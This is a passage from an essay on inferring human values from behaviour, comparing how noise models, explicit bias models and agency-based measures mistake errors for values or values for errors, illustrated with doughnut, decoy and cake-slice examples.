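| Habit | Value | Error, if a test can separate it from taste | Value, if the habit is cheap to describe | Simulations for noise, reasoning for the rest |
| Decoy effect | A value that shifts with the mix of menus | Error, once someone picks a neutral menu | Value that depends on the menu | Experiments show the effect, reasoning gives the inferences |
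| Inner conflict | Can rank what every part rejects above what every part prefers to it | Recovers the parts in some cases, without a winner | A circular goal, or none | Reasoning from the definitions |

The agency column has no experiments on people behind it, so it is the least certain.

### A rule and its exceptions

The table suggests that noise models mistake errors that repeat for values, explicit error models do the same with errors missing from their list, and agency measures do so with errors that are simple to describe as goals.

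Noise models can interpret some repeated errors correctly. Someone who gives in on 40 percent of shop days has a recurring weakness, but the learner still ranks salad first because they choose it more often than not. Repeated errors may also fade. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a person whose average loss shrinks to zero as they learn. An observer can eventually infer what this person likes best in each situation, but generally learns nothing about how they rank the other options. Laidlaw and Dragan's version of the noise model assumes that errors repeat and can treat a habit as a mistake unless it is very harmful, although they tested it only with known rewards.

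Errors that don't repeat can also mislead a noise learner. The voting agent picked at random from the full menu, which was enough to make the learner rank spoiled soup above doughnuts. Repetition is a warning sign, but the learner's ranking depends on how often the person chooses each option.

Leaving a bias out of an explicit error model is sometimes harmless. Peysakhovich simulated two kinds of self-control. In the first, the effort of resisting temptation now depends on what the person will actually do later. In the second, it depends on what they would do if they gave in from then on, so they keep much farther away from the doughnut that tempts them. A learner that assumed the first kind still ranked the preferences of people of the second kind correctly, but one that assumed the second kind got the preferences of people of the first kind wrong.

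A learner can mistake a bias for a value even when its model includes that bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether behavior can identify a bias at all, and discusses confirmation bias, which appears in learning experiments as a faster response to good news than to bad. Suppose someone's estimate of a doughnut's value moves 30 percent of the way toward 1 after a good one and 10 percent of the way toward 0 after a bad one. If half the doughnuts are good, the estimate settles around 0.75 instead of 0.5. An unbiased person who enjoys a good doughnut one and a half times as much would have the same average estimate, so a learner that sees only how often each person buys one cannot tell them apart, even with this exact bias in its model. It could if every doughnut became good, because the biased person's estimate would rise to 1 and the unbiased person's to 1.5.

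Agency measures can recognize an error even when it is short to describe as a goal, if the person's full policy reveals it. Someone who buys doughnuts because they think the salad bar is closed will stop when they see a sign saying that it's open. To explain this without a false belief, the goal has to become "a doughnut near the shop, unless there is a sign", and healthy eating combined with a false belief may then be the shorter explanation. An error that takes a long description can still be mistaken for a value if the person is skilled enough, because the measure includes the error in the goal whenever doing so raises the score by more than the penalty for the extra description. For the perfect agent with one flaw, adding the flaw to the goal raised the score from finite to infinite, which would outweigh the penalty for a description of any length.

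### Values dismissed as errors

A learner can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real but unusual value. *Learning (meta-)preferences* gives the example of a dinner guest who takes the second-largest piece of cake to avoid seeming greedy. Suppose the slices weigh 60 and 80 grams, and the guest takes the 60. At the next dinner there is also a 100-gram slice, and the guest takes the 80. The largest slice changed the guest's choice between the other two even though the guest didn't take it, as a decoy would.

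An explicit learner with terms for context effects can explain this as the 100-gram slice making the 80-gram slice more attractive. If it then discards context effects as biases, it also discards the guest's manners, and more dinners only make its estimate of the size of the "bias" more precise. A noise learner that attaches value only to weight also does badly, because it infers that 60 and 80 grams are equally good and that the guest chose between them at random. If value can depend on a slice's rank, however, the noise learner learns the real rule within a few dinners. An agency measure should also do well here, because "not the largest slice" is a short goal that fits every choice.

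Agency measures are more likely to dismiss values that are complicated or that people pursue badly. Suppose the person ate the two doughnuts among the ten lunches on unrelated dates, the birthdays of their late parents, who loved doughnuts. The toy calculation would treat these acts of remembrance as mistakes, and so would a noise learner that pooled the lunches. An agency measure is also more likely to dismiss the value someone places on playing the violin if they still play poorly after 20 years of practice, since a simple policy might produce music that is no worse.

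The explicit treatment carries the greatest risk overall because it can dismiss any amount of regular behavior as error if the behavior resembles a bias on its list. The other two treat regular behavior as evidence of value, so they will usually preserve an unusual value that shows up regularly, provided the learner can represent it. Horter and colleagues recommend that future methods treat preference data as context-dependent and systematically biased. That is sensible for puzzles with right answers, but the guest's choice depends on context without being biased.

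Asking people which of their own tendencies are biases would help, but the question has to be specific. In an anecdote from the same essay, Sidney Morgenbesser ordered apple pie when the choice was apple or blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waitress told him there was also cherry. Many people would agree that an option they turn down shouldn't change their choice between the others. The guest might agree too, and would still defend taking the second-largest slice. A learner that asked only about the general principle would take the guest's agreement to mean that the polite choice was a mistake.
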